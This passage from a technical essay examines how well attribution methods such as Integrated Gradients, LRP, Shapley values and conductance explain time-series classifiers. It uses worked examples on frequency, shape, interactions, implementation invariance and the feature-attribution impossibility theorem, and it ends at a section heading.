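It is difficult to judge how much better the resulting maps are. *TimeSliver* (2026) includes a test that measures the change in a class's output when 2% of the time points are selected, with higher values being better. On recordings of brain activity, TimeX++ reached 0.12 ± 0.16 and Integrated Gradients 0.16 ± 0.17, against −0.11 ± 0.2 for random scores. The two methods' ranges also overlap on the other two datasets, a set of sound recordings and FordA. This test is a perturbation measure and has the weaknesses that Baer and colleagues found in such measures, but its results show no clear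 advantage for the more elaborate TimeX++ over the older Integrated Gradients.

Comparisons that define the truly salient positions in advance avoid that weakness. *CoLaX* (2026) compares a new method this way with Integrated Gradients, Dynamask, WinIT, TimeX, TimeX++, ShapeX and others. But it defines a map as having one score per time point, even for series with several channels. The comparison can therefore test whether a method finds the right time point, but not whether it finds the right channel, which was the harder task in 2020.

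### What follows from the errors

The evidence supports a limited version of the first claim. Attribution maps for time series often misidentify the important channels, their finer rankings are unstable, and maps from plain gradients are sometimes no better than chance. However, Integrated Gradients on a TCN clearly beat random scores even without repair.

These problems are not yet a reason to look inside the network. Guided training, learned masks and rescaling all address the errors without examining the network's components. Internal explanations would also lack a ground truth to check them against. Someone who claims that a certain unit detects the start of a level shift still has to show that the network relies on that unit, and may choose a misleading test. The ambiguity over suppressors would also remain, because it comes from two meanings of "important".

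If perturbation tests can favour the worse map, the critics are right that choosing the method with the best test score is not enough, and independent evidence about what the network uses would be valuable. Experiments on internal components might provide this evidence, but so can better experiments on the input. To find out whether a classifier measures a level shift by its edges or by the background, an engineer could move one edge without changing the background, then lower the background without moving the edges, and compare the outputs.

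## What a score for each time point cannot say

A map scores only time points and channels, so even one with none of these errors can leave out the pattern the network responds to. This can happen when the pattern is a frequency, a shape, the order of two events, or a combination in which neither part has an effect alone.

### Frequency

Take series of eight measurements that follow a wave:

$$x_n = \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k n}{8} + \varphi\right), \qquad n = 0, \dots, 7$$

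The wave completes one cycle in the slow class ($k = 1$) and two in the fast class ($k = 2$). The phase $\varphi$, which sets where in its cycle the wave starts, is random. A single measurement therefore takes the same values equally often in both classes and cannot be used to distinguish them.

A Fourier transform rewrites the eight measurements as eight coefficients without losing any information. One coefficient gives the average level, and the others give the strength of waves with one, two, three and four cycles. Waves of up to three cycles have a cosine coefficient $a_k$ and a sine coefficient $b_k$, and $a_k^2 + b_k^2$ is the squared height of the wave, whatever its phase. A classifier could score the slow class with

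$$f(x) = (a_1^2 + b_1^2) - (a_2^2 + b_2^2)$$

which is 1 for every slow wave and −1 for every fast one. With a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients gives each measurement of a slow wave a score of $x_n^2/4$:

| Time point | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow wave, phase 0° | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Slow wave, phase 90° | 0 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

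Time points 0 and 4 have the highest scores in one series and no score in the other, although both series belong to the same class. The average score over all phases is 0.125 at every time point. Scoring the fast class with $-f$ gives the same averages, so the average maps of the two classes are identical.

Applied to the Fourier coefficients, Integrated Gradients gives $a_1^2$ and $b_1^2$ to the two coefficients of the one-cycle wave and zero to the other six. In a recording of 5,000 time points, the average time point would get 1/5,000 of the total, while the Fourier scores would still fall on two coefficients. (This assumes a whole number of cycles. Otherwise, some of the wave leaks into neighbouring coefficients.)

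The spacing of the high scores in a single map reveals the frequency, but only because the map is the squared series divided by 4, and the same spacing is visible in the series itself. A classifier that measured total energy, $\frac{1}{4}\sum_n x_n^2$, and ignored frequency would produce the same map, so the spacing does not show that the classifier uses frequency.

Interference between waves makes the map even harder to read. Adding a three-cycle wave of the same height at phase 0° turns the slow series into (2, 0, 0, 0, −2, 0, 0, 0). The frequency classifier ignores the added wave, and its map is (0.5, 0, 0, 0, 0.5, 0, 0, 0). The energy classifier's map is (1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0). Either map would suggest that the network detects two spikes. The Fourier scores do distinguish the classifiers, because the added wave scores 0 for the frequency classifier and 1 for the energy classifier, while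 the slow wave scores 1 for both.

*Time series saliency maps* (Kechris, Dan and Atienza, 2025) makes a similar point with a hand-built convolutional network. One of the network's two filters passes frequencies below 2.5 Hz and the other passes those above. Each filter's output goes through a ReLU and is then averaged over time. When the input was a 1 Hz or 4 Hz wave, the time map highlighted points at regular intervals but did not make clear that the network separates waves by frequency. The frequency map put all the credit on the wave's own frequency.

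### Moving the scores to another description

Researchers can explain a network in terms of frequencies even if it takes raw measurements as input. Let $T$ be a transform, such as the Fourier transform, with inverse $T^{-1}$, and place both before the network:

$$f(x) = f\big(T^{-1}(T(x))\big)$$

The output stays the same because the inverse undoes the transform. But the coefficients $z = T(x)$ form a new layer, and an attribution method can score them as if they were the input. *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers* (Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2023) introduced this construction, which needs no retraining.

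They mostly combine it with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an attribution method that passes the class score backwards through the network. At each layer, LRP divides a unit's share among the units that fed it, in proportion to their contributions. The inspection layer adds one more division. If frequency $k$ contributes $c_{k,n}$ to the measurement $x_n$, its score is

$$R_k = \sum_n \frac{c_{k,n}}{x_n} R_n$$

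and the total stays the same.

Kechris and colleagues instead apply Integrated Gradients to the coefficients directly. For a transform with real coefficients, their cross-domain version is

$$R_k = (z_k - z'_k) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial (f \circ T^{-1})\big(z' + \alpha(z - z')\big)}{\partial z_k}\, d\alpha$$

where $z'$ is the transformed baseline. They extend the formula to complex coefficients by adding the contributions of the real and imaginary parts, and the scores still add up to the change in output. Besides Fourier coefficients, they use wavelets (short waves that each cover a limited stretch of time), independent components (estimates of the separate sources mixed together in several channels) and a split into trend and season.

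For the Fourier transform, they show that cross-domain Integrated Gradients gives the same result as dividing ordinary Integrated Gradients scores among the frequencies. This does not hold where a measurement is exactly zero, because dividing its score then involves 0/0, which is undefined. Vielhaben and colleagues treat 0/0 as 0. In the series (2, 0, 0, 0, −2, 0, 0, 0), that would give each wave 0.5, while the direct calculation correctly gives the slow wave 1 and the other 0.

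### Tests on voices, heartbeats and machines

Vielhaben and colleagues first trained a small network to report which of four waves were present in a signal of 2,560 measurements. LRP, Integrated Gradients and the gradient multiplied by the input all put 94% of the positive relevance on the correct frequencies with little noise, and 80% with strong noise. The plain gradient put only 51% and 46% there. The researchers also tried a transform that computes frequencies separately within short windows. With windows a tenth of the signal's length, LRP's share dropped to 36% and 29%, because short windows blur neighbouring frequencies.

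One network classified the speaker's sex from recordings of spoken digits with 92% accuracy. Its time maps spread relevance fairly evenly over the loud part of the recording. For female voices, its frequency maps highlighted 182–255 Hz and 392–487 Hz, which roughly match the basic pitch of a female voice and its first overtone. A second network, trained on the frequencies themselves, relied mostly on the basic pitch. The relevance scores of the two networks had an average correlation of only 0.43, so the networks had learned different ways to do the same task.

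The researchers also planted a shortcut by adding noise to every spoken zero in the training data. The network then labelled 98% of noisy recordings as zero, whatever the digit. In the frequency map, relevance was concentrated below 50 Hz, where the noise was. The time map marked the silent beginning and end of the recording as relevant, which was a weaker clue.

The evidence from an ECG network is less certain. Its time map seemed to show that it relied on the sharp central spike of the heartbeat, which would be medically sensible. But in 44.3% of test recordings, the zero-frequency coefficient, which represents the average voltage, had the highest frequency score. Vielhaben and colleagues concluded that the network used a shortcut. However, they had padded each beat to 1.5 seconds. If they padded with zeros, the average also depended on the beat's duration, which can matter medically. Changing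 the average voltage and the duration separately would show which one the network used.

Frequency scores did not always do better than time-point scores in perturbation tests. For a spoken-digit classifier, the researchers started from an empty signal and added the highest-scored parts first. They then averaged the probability of the correct digit, giving extra weight to the early steps. With Integrated Gradients, the average was 0.60 for frequencies and 0.34 for time points, but with LRP it was higher for time points, at 0.73 compared with 0.66.

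Kechris and colleagues found a larger difference in a network that estimates heart rate from a wrist sensor. Deleting the top 3% of frequencies changed the estimate by 66 beats per minute on average, compared with 10 for the top 3% of time points and 9 for random frequencies. The comparison with time points is not quite fair, because a regular pulse concentrates most of its energy in a few frequencies, so deleting those removes more of the signal. The individual maps were still informative. In one example, where the estimate was off by about one beat per minute, the scores fell on the heart's frequency and its double. In another, where it was off by 27, they fell on frequencies unrelated to the heart.

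Two methods from 2026 extend this work. *Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers* presents XACT, which learns a mask over the coefficients. In tests on the paired tones of a telephone keypad, with up to four irrelevant tones mixed in, XACT's two highest-scored coefficients were correct 97% of the time, compared with 93% for FreqRISE, which averages over random masks, and 84% for LRP. On real recordings of sleep and speech, no method was best on every measure.

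The sleep results also showed a weakness in the test. The network classified about 80% of the recordings correctly, but when given only FreqRISE's top-ranked coefficients, it assigned the correct class an average probability of 0.95. FreqRISE had apparently found inputs that produced the right answer more reliably than the original recordings did, which makes them a poor guide to how the network handles those recordings.

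*CENDRe* (Holzapfel, Posada Moreno and Trimpe, 2026) groups similar network activations from many recordings into "concepts", then uses gradients to find the parts of the input that increase each concept's presence. On synthetic data whose classes differed in frequency, the time maps of these concepts had no interpretable pattern, while the frequency maps highlighted specific bands. On vibration recordings from faulty bearings, one concept corresponded to a peak near 2,000 Hz at the drive end of the machine. The method works only for convolutional networks, and it measures a concept's importance from gradients, without intervening on the activations that form it.

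### Shape and order

A shape depends on low values as well as high ones, and a zero baseline can hide the low ones. Consider a score for sharp peaks in a series of three measurements:

$$f(x) = x_2 - \frac{x_1 + x_3}{2}$$

For the series (0, 3, 0), occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values all give (0, 3, 0). A classifier that used only the middle value would get the same map. The low values on either side make the peak sharp, but they get scores of zero because they equal the baseline. The gradient, (−½, 1, −½), shows their role here, but for a more complicated function it would describe only the effect of small changes.

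Good time maps can show where a shape is. On data where rising and falling stretches determined the class, *TimeX++* (2024) reports that its maps matched the relevant peaks, while Integrated Gradients highlighted areas that were too large. Holzapfel and colleagues found that their maps for a square pulse emphasised its corners, much as the maps for level shifts probably marked the change points. The reader still has to work out from the two highlighted corners that the pattern is a square.

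*ShapeX* (2025) scores whole segments instead of individual time points. Its area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well the scores pick out the correct time points, was on average 58% higher than the next-best method's, though precision alone declined slightly. A segment score identifies the shape if the method's set of characteristic shapes includes it, but the network could still be using only part of the segment.

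An attribution map can also fail to show whether a classifier depends on the order of the values. Suppose a pulse precedes a dip, as in (0, 1, 0, −1, 0). One classifier measures the largest fall from any value to a later one, and another measures the range between the highest and lowest values. Both output 2, and with a zero baseline, both get the map (0, 1, 0, 1, 0). Reversing the series reduces the first classifier's output to 1 but leaves the second's at 2, because only the first depends on order.

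The Fourier transform worked well for the sine waves but is a poor choice here. A series and its reverse have the same strength at every frequency and differ only in phase. Adding up the sine and cosine scores for each frequency made the earlier result easy to read, but here it would discard the phase information.

### Combinations and interaction scores

A network may also need two events together, such as a particular wave on one ECG lead and a particular spike on another. Let $v$ be the output when neither event, one of them or both are present. Three simple rules have the same Shapley values:

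| Rule | Output with neither, first, second, both | Occlusion | Shapley values | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output requires both | 0, 0, 0, 1 | (1, 1) | (½, ½) | 1 |
| Each event adds half | 0, ½, ½, 1 | (½, ½) | (½, ½) | 0 |
| Either event suffices | 0, 1, 1, 1 | (0, 0) | (½, ½) | −1 |

The last column contains an interaction score, which is the effect of the pair beyond the sum of the separate effects:

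$$I_{12} = v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{1\}) - v(\{2\}) + v(\varnothing)$$

Occlusion also separates these three rules, but with thousands of inputs it would not show which inputs interact. When there are more than two inputs, interaction methods calculate the same difference with various sets of the other inputs present and take a weighted average.

*Boosted top tagging and its interpretation using Shapley values* (2022), a particle physics paper, describes a common version that arranges the results in a matrix. Each input's main effect is on the diagonal, and each pair's interaction is split equally between two cells. This explains why $x_1$ has a Shapley value of 0 in the function $|x_2 - x_1|$ at (1, 3). On its own, $x_1$ raises the output by 1. The interaction is 2 − 1 − 3 = −2, and the half assigned to $x_1$, −1, cancels that increase.

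*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) assigns credit to groups of inputs up to a chosen size. With that size set to two, it gives $x_1$ a score of 1, $x_2$ a score of 3 and the pair a score of −2, which again add up to the output of 2.

The main obstacle to scoring groups of inputs is the number of groups. The 300 inputs of the Japanese vowel classifier form 44,850 pairs and about 4.5 million triples, and a twelve-lead ECG with 60,000 inputs has about 1.8 billion pairs. For the vowel classifier, even the simplest calculation, which removes each pair once from the full input, takes 45,151 runs of the network, compared with 301 for occlusion. A full Shapley average must also vary which other inputs are present. Sarpong and Commey describe Integrated Hessians, a gradient-based alternative that uses second derivatives along a path but still produces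 a score for every pair.

Grouping inputs makes the task manageable. *Interpretation of Time-Series Deep Models* (2023) describes TimeSHAP, which can treat all the channels at one time point as a single feature. This would reduce the vowel classifier to 25 features and 300 pairs. *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure* (2024) compares two chosen sets of inputs. On an ECG, these could be the two waves a cardiologist suspects. But an analyst who knows which sets to compare has already found much of the pattern.

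Interaction scores are also ambiguous. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) points out that a negative interaction can mean either that two features substitute for each other or that one switches the other off. Suppose a network responds to a spike on one lead unless another lead shows interference. Its output is 1 for the spike alone and 0 for the interference alone, both or neither, so the interaction is −1. The interaction is also −1 if either event is enough to produce an output of 1. In this example, the effect of each event alone distinguishes the two cases. Interaction scores would not help with the pulse and the dip either, because the interaction there is zero for both classifiers.

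### Choosing the description in advance

With these methods, attribution can express a frequency, a shape or a combination if the analyst provides suitable terms. This weakens the claim that attribution can't express what a network responds to. Knowing which terms to provide is still difficult, and Kechris and colleagues warn that a poor choice will produce "clean-looking saliency maps that may be semantically misleading".

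The choice of transform made a large difference in their own comparisons. They removed inputs in order of importance and added up the resulting changes in the prediction, so higher totals are better. On the PAM dataset, with average values replacing the removed inputs, Fourier coefficients scored 0.21 and the cepstrum, which is computed from the logarithm of the frequency spectrum, scored 1.18. On the Wafer dataset, Fourier coefficients scored higher, at 0.77 compared with 0.24 for the cepstrum. An analyst could try several transforms and keep the one with the highest score, but perturbation tests are not reliable enough to show which transform is best. Some researchers instead learn a dictionary of patterns from the network's activations. *Dissecting Chronos* (Mishra, 2026) does this for a forecasting model.

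Even with the right transform, attribution methods only score parts of the input. In the hand-built network of Kechris and colleagues, the frequency scores matched the filters' behaviour, but the researchers already knew what each filter did. In a trained network, a high score at 4 Hz would show that the 4 Hz part of the signal mattered, but not which filter or attention head detects it.

### Signal properties in attention heads

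One study did try to connect signal properties to components. Munasinghe and Wickramanayake presented a method called TranSPAN in *Unveiling Signal Property Usage in Transformers for Time Series Classification*, a 2025 NeurIPS workshop paper. For each transformer, they trained a decoder, a second network that reconstructs the original series from the output of the transformer's layers. They then masked one attention head at a time, reconstructed the series again and used wavelets to measure how much each of six properties dropped: frequency, amplitude, phase, trend, seasonality and sharp transitions. If a property dropped by more than 20%, they considered the masked head responsible for extracting it.

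The researchers tested a standard transformer and three variants designed for time series or movement data on three datasets (human activity, heartbeats and FordA). Masking heads in the standard transformer caused only small drops, which they interpreted as weak use of signal properties. GTN, a variant that uses gates to combine information across variables, had the largest and most even drops. Lower layers mainly affected amplitude, frequency and sharp transitions, while deeper layers affected trend and seasonality. Training with smaller batches made the networks more responsive to fine local properties.

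Another possible explanation for the small drops in the standard transformer is that several heads carry the same information, so the others still supply it when one is masked. The large drops do not establish that the classifier uses the information a head carries, because a reconstruction shows only what is available in the network's output. The final layer could ignore the trend of a heartbeat even if a head carries it well. Testing this would require masking the head and measuring the change in the class score.

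## Why identical attributions can come from different mechanisms

Suppose an attribution map had none of these problems: its scores were accurate and it used the right terms, whether frequencies, shapes or combinations. Kalnāre and colleagues' objection, that attribution methods stop at the model boundary, would still apply. It can be written as an argument with three premises:

1. Many attribution methods depend only on the function a network computes.
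2. Different networks can compute the same function.
3. An explanation of mechanism must tell such networks apart.

Therefore, these methods cannot explain mechanism.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so any dispute has to be about whether the premises are true and which attribution methods they cover.

### Two networks that compute the same function

Take the two-point series again and let $d = x_2 - x_1$. Two small networks score the class "change":

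$$A(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(d) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-d), \qquad B(x) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(d) - d$$

Network A has one unit that responds to rises and another that responds to falls, and it adds their outputs. Network B has only the unit for rises. It doubles that unit's output and subtracts the signed change $d$ through a direct path, much like a residual connection. Both networks output 2 for a rise of 2, where A computes 2 + 0 and B computes 4 − 2, and for a fall of 2, where A computes 0 + 2 and B computes 0 − (−2).

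Both networks output $|d|$ for every possible series. The gradient, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values therefore each give A and B the same map, whatever the input and baseline. Setting parts of the networks to zero does separate them:

| Intervention | A, rise of 2 | B, rise of 2 | A, fall of 2 | B, fall of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Set ReLU(*d*) to 0 | 0 | −2 | 2 | 2 |
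| Set the other path to 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The difference appears only for the rise. An experimenter who tried these interventions on falling series alone would find no difference between the networks.

The maps differ only when the two measurements are equal. At that point $|d|$ has no slope, but common software sets the slope of ReLU at zero to 0 and returns a gradient anyway, which is (0, 0) for A and (1, −1) for B. This difference comes from the software's convention and doesn't help the user understand either network.

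Some differences between equivalent networks are not differences in mechanism. Swapping the order of two units leaves the function unchanged, as does doubling the weights into a ReLU and halving the weight out of it, and few people would expect an explanation to distinguish those cases. The difference between A and B is more serious. In A, the unit for rises produces the entire response to a rise, while in B the same unit's effect is partly cancelled by a path with the opposite effect.

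### Implementation invariance

Sundararajan and colleagues deliberately required attribution methods to ignore differences in mechanism. Under their requirement, which they named implementation invariance, a method should give identical scores to two networks that produce equal outputs for all inputs. They reasoned that attribution divides the credit for an output among the inputs, a task defined without reference to how the network is built. Training can also produce different parameters for the same function, depending on the random starting values, and they thought it undesirable for the scores to change for that reason. They conceded in their conclusion that they had not addressed "the logic employed by the network".

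Some researchers also treat this invariance as a test of faithfulness. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, trace the idea to Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), who held that an explanation should not change between functionally equivalent models. Correct descriptions of the units in A and B would fail this test because they differ. The test suits explanations of what a network does with its inputs, but not explanations of how the network does it.

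*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that other researchers found counterexamples to the original 2017 uniqueness claims for Integrated Gradients, and it proves four new uniqueness results. These results concern which input attribution method to choose, so they would not help anyone tell A from B.

Some attribution methods do violate implementation invariance. DeepLIFT replaces slopes with ratios. For each unit, it divides the change in output between the baseline and the input by the change in the unit's own input, then passes these ratios backwards through the layers. Sundararajan and colleagues tested it, along with LRP, on this pair of networks:

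$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

$$g = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

The inner parts differ only when $x_1$ is below 1, and both networks output 0 in that case, so $f$ and $g$ are the same function. For example, both output 1 for the input (3, 1) and 0 for a baseline of (0, 0).

In $f$, the input to the outer ReLU goes from −1 to 1 while its output goes from 0 to 1, so the ratio of output change to input change is ½. The inner units contribute changes of 3 and −1, so DeepLIFT gives (1.5, −0.5). In $g$, the input to the unit that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1)$ goes from −1 to 2 while its output goes from 0 to 2, so the ratio is ⅔. The outer ReLU has a ratio of 1, so DeepLIFT gives (3 × ⅔, −1) = (2, −1). Integrated Gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both networks.

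LRP gives the same two maps as DeepLIFT if it assigns no credit to constants such as the −1. If it assigns them credit, it gives (3, −1) for both networks.

Many methods produce attributions that depend only on the function, but not all do, and the exceptions don't help much. With the input (1, 3) and a baseline of zero, DeepLIFT and LRP both return (−1, 3) for A and for B, so they don't distinguish the two networks. Their maps do differ for $f$ and $g$, but the scores still refer only to $x_1$ and $x_2$. A reader can't tell from (2, −1) that the network subtracts 1 before its first ReLU rather than after it.

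Implementation invariance is hard to observe in trained networks because two of them rarely compute exactly the same function. In *Signal or noise?*, Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026) trained convolutional networks on more than 870,000 ECGs, using ten random starting points for each of nine diagnoses. All the networks discriminated well, but for most of the 12 attribution methods, maps from networks that differed only in their starting points had a mean correlation between 0.41 and 0.65. These correlations are compatible with perfect invariance, since equally accurate networks can use different parts of the heartbeat.

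High agreement doesn't prove that a method is good either. SmoothGrad had the highest agreement, at 0.82, but its maps remained partly correlated with the originals after the researchers randomised all the network's weights.

### Attribution to units inside the network

Attribution methods can also score components. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, extended Integrated Gradients to hidden units with a measure they called conductance. It counts only the part of each slope that passes through the unit $y$:

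$$\mathrm{Cond}^y(x) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial y}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

As with Integrated Gradients, the scores within a layer add up to the total change in output.

For the series (1, 3) with a baseline of zero, the units for rises and falls in network A have conductances of 2 and 0. In network B, the unit for rises has a conductance of 4 and the direct path has −2. Both pairs add up to 2, but the individual values distinguish the networks. Each conductance also equals the drop in output when that part is set to zero, because the output is the sum of the parts.

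Dhamdhere and colleagues compared conductance with ablation in a network that recognises objects in photographs. For each image, 5 to 10 of the network's 5,484 filters accounted for the classification. On a sample of 100 images, they removed filters in order of conductance. The predicted label changed after 3.7 removals on average, and only three images needed more than ten removals. When they ranked the filters by another measure, which ignores how much a filter's activation changes, removing the top ten changed the label for only five images.

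Conductance correlated at 0.79 with the effect of removing a single filter. Multiplying each activation by its gradient gave a higher correlation, 0.92, though Dhamdhere and colleagues argue that removing filters one at a time favours that measure.

*Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje, 2018) later proved that conductance is Integrated Gradients applied to a hidden layer, along the path the layer's activations take as the input changes. The same mathematics can therefore describe inputs or components, depending on where it is applied.

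Attribution patching is a cheaper method of the same kind. Activation patching copies a component's activation from one run into another and measures the effect, so it needs a separate run for every component. Attribution patching estimates the effect from the slope. If a component has activation $a$ in the original run and $\tilde a$ in the other, and $M$ is the output of interest, then

$$\Delta M \approx \frac{\partial M}{\partial a} \cdot (\tilde a - a)$$

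*Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026) explains that two forward runs and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effects of all components.

Like input gradients, the estimates can be poor because the slope may be zero even though removing the component would change the output. For connections between components of a language model, *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found only a weak relationship between the estimated and measured effects (R² = 0.27), and the estimates were about twice as large as they should have been.

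Better versions combine slopes with some actual interventions or recomputation. An attention weight close to 0 or 1 barely responds to small changes, so *AtP* (2024) recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses slopes only for the steps after them. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) reports that four components accounted for 80% of the test error on the language model GPT-2, so measuring those four directly would remove most of the error.

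### Inputs and components

Critics sometimes present attribution and causal experiment as alternatives. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, list attribution separately from "bona fide causal intervention". The distinction fits their main example, the weights of attention heads, because reading a weight changes nothing. Kadem and Zheng describe language experiments in which researchers replaced the attention weights with very different ones and got the same predictions.

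But occlusion is itself an intervention. According to the definition of causation that Millière and Buckner use, $X$ directly causes $Y$ if some intervention on $X$ would change $Y$ while everything else stays fixed. Occlusion meets this definition, with a measurement as $X$. The methods differ both in what they score and in whether they carry out a change or estimate its effect:

| | Inputs | Components |
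|---|---|---|
| Estimate from slopes | Gradient, Integrated Gradients | Conductance, attribution patching |
| Make the change and rerun | Occlusion, Shapley values | Ablation, activation patching |

The argument about mechanism applies to the whole column for inputs, including its causal experiments, and to nothing in the column for components.

Component interventions can show whether one part of a network is enough to change its answer. Cirillo and colleagues intervened on a transformer that classifies environmental sounds. While the network processed a recording of rain, they replaced the output of its first MLP block with the output from a recording of a vacuum cleaner. The score for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753, and the network's answer changed. The same replacement in the second or third block also changed the answer. Swapping the recordings themselves would have changed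 it too, but would not have shown that any of these three blocks could do so alone. A single block can still contain a great deal of computation, so this result is a first step towards identifying the full mechanism.

### When behaviour is the same

A defender of attribution can argue that an explanation does not need to distinguish networks A and B. If both give the same output for every possible ECG, every patient will receive the same diagnosis from both.

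This objection is convincing for networks that compute the same function and that nobody will modify. But in practice, people usually know only that two networks agree on the available data. If all the available series rise, A is indistinguishable from a network C that outputs $d$, although C's output would be negative for a falling series. Examining A's components would reveal a unit that is inactive on all the available data but connected to the output, a warning that A might behave differently on other series.

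*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) describes a similar case, in which 15 recurrent networks were trained to predict acute kidney injury within 48 hours from the hospital records of 703,782 patients. The networks differed only in their random starting values and in which of three types of recurrent unit they used. On ordinary test data, they all scored between 34.59 and 36.61 on a normalised measure of precision and recall.

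The researchers then shifted the time of day in the test records and removed blood tests that were not directly relevant to the diagnosis. They wanted to know whether the networks relied on hospital routine, such as when staff order tests, as well as on the patient's condition. Performance fell and the networks' scores spread out. Two LSTMs that differed only in their random starting values reacted very differently, and most of the decisions that changed in one network were for different patients or times than those that changed in the other.

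The models' equal test scores did not reveal important differences between them, but the researchers found these differences by changing the inputs, without examining any component. Similarly, one falling series would be enough to tell A from C. Looking inside the network is most useful when nobody knows which inputs to try.

Mechanism matters more directly when someone wants to change the network. Suppose an engineer wants the classifier to respond only to falls. In A, deleting the unit for rises leaves $\mathrm{ReLU}(-d)$, as intended. In B, the same deletion leaves $-d$, which gives rises a negative score. The engineer should instead reduce the unit's weight in B from 2 to 1, since $\mathrm{ReLU}(d) - d = \mathrm{ReLU}(-d)$. No input attribution could show which repair each network needs.

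The two networks can also respond differently to retraining. For example, we can train each for one step of gradient descent on a single series that rises by 2, with a target score of 0, adjusting only the weights that lead to the output. The loss is half the squared error, and the learning rate is 0.1. The step lowers A's weight for rises from 1 to 0.6 and leaves its weight for falls at 1. In B, both paths are active, so the weights change from 2 and −1 to 1.6 and −1.4. For the rise of 2, A now outputs 1.2 and B outputs 0.4. For a fall of 2, A still outputs 2, but B's output increases from 2 to 2.8.

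An engineer can make some repairs without understanding the network's components. In the hospital study, a network retrained without the time of day did just as well on the ordinary test data. But this method removes an entire input, so it can't be used when the unwanted pattern is in an input the network needs.

People who will edit or retrain a network therefore have good reason to require an explanation that distinguishes it from equivalent networks. Those who only want to know how the finished network uses its inputs can reasonably do without that distinction.

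### The impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in *PNAS* in 2024) proves a strong negative result about whether methods such as Integrated Gradients and SHAP can predict a model's behaviour.

Suppose a user wants to know whether the class score rises or falls when one measurement increases slightly. The user has only the attribution scores and some rule for interpreting them. Let the specificity be the rule's lowest probability of answering correctly across all the networks for which the score rises, and let the sensitivity be the lowest across those for which it falls. Then, for any rule,

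$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

Tossing a coin already achieves ½ + ½. The theorem also covers other pairs of behaviours, such as whether the output changes at all.

The result holds under three conditions. First, the attribution method must be complete, meaning that its scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. It must also be linear, so that if the network is a sum of separate functions of separate inputs, each input gets the score its own function would give it. Second, the baseline must lie outside the small range of values in question at least some of the time. Third, the possible networks must include ones that combine the local behaviour with straight-line pieces elsewhere, and ReLU networks of moderate size can do this.

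The idea behind the proof is simple enough to show with one measurement, an input of 3 and a baseline of 0. Consider two functions:

$$u(x) = x, \qquad v(x) = \begin{cases} 1.4x & \text{if } x \le 2.5 \\ 6 - x & \text{if } x > 2.5 \end{cases}$$

Both $u$ and $v$ go from 0 at the baseline to 3 at the input, so any complete method must give the measurement a score of 3 for both. But raising the measurement slightly above 3 increases $u$ and decreases $v$. Completeness ties the score to the total change from the baseline, while the user is asking what happens near the input. Between the baseline and the input, the function can take any shape that produces the required score. If there are other measurements, the functions can ignore them, and linearity ensures that the score remains 3.

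Increasing a measurement with a positive score therefore may not increase the output, and changing a measurement with a score of zero may still affect the output. In the two-point series, for example, $x_1$ has a Shapley value of 0, but the output falls as $x_1$ rises.

The theorem covers the worst case, which training may rarely produce, but Bilodeau and colleagues also give evidence on typical cases. For the simple functions $ax^n - x$ at $x = 1$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution, they prove that under certain baselines, complete and linear methods get the direction of the slope wrong between 25% and 50% of the time.

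They also trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They tested whether attribution methods could show if an input should go up or down to raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to that input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all of these tests. Gradients and two other local methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was near chance on the images.

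None of the datasets were time series, and the image tests were about single pixels, whereas users usually look at whole regions. The theorem extends to groups of inputs, but the experiments provide less evidence about how reliable a broad highlighted stretch of an ECG would be.

The theorem does not affect using attribution to divide up the change from a baseline, and the score of 3 is correct for that purpose. The theorem also does not apply to the gradient, which distinguishes $u$ from $v$ and which Bilodeau and colleagues prove reliable for sufficiently small changes. Nor does it apply to occlusion, which is not generally complete, but occlusion still gives 3 for both functions and so cannot distinguish them.

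The theorem also does not show that explanations must refer to components. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the exact question and then running the network on many altered inputs, which does not require looking inside it. For a group of ten inputs, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a change of more than 1% in the output with over 90% probability, if each input can vary by 5% and the output cannot change faster than the inputs. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of inputs, and for one input their formula gives only five.

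Internal attributions have the same weakness. If $x$ were the activation of a hidden unit, its conductance would also be 3 in both cases, so it would not show whether slightly increasing the activation raises the output. A researcher would have to intervene on the unit to find out.

### Responses since the theorem

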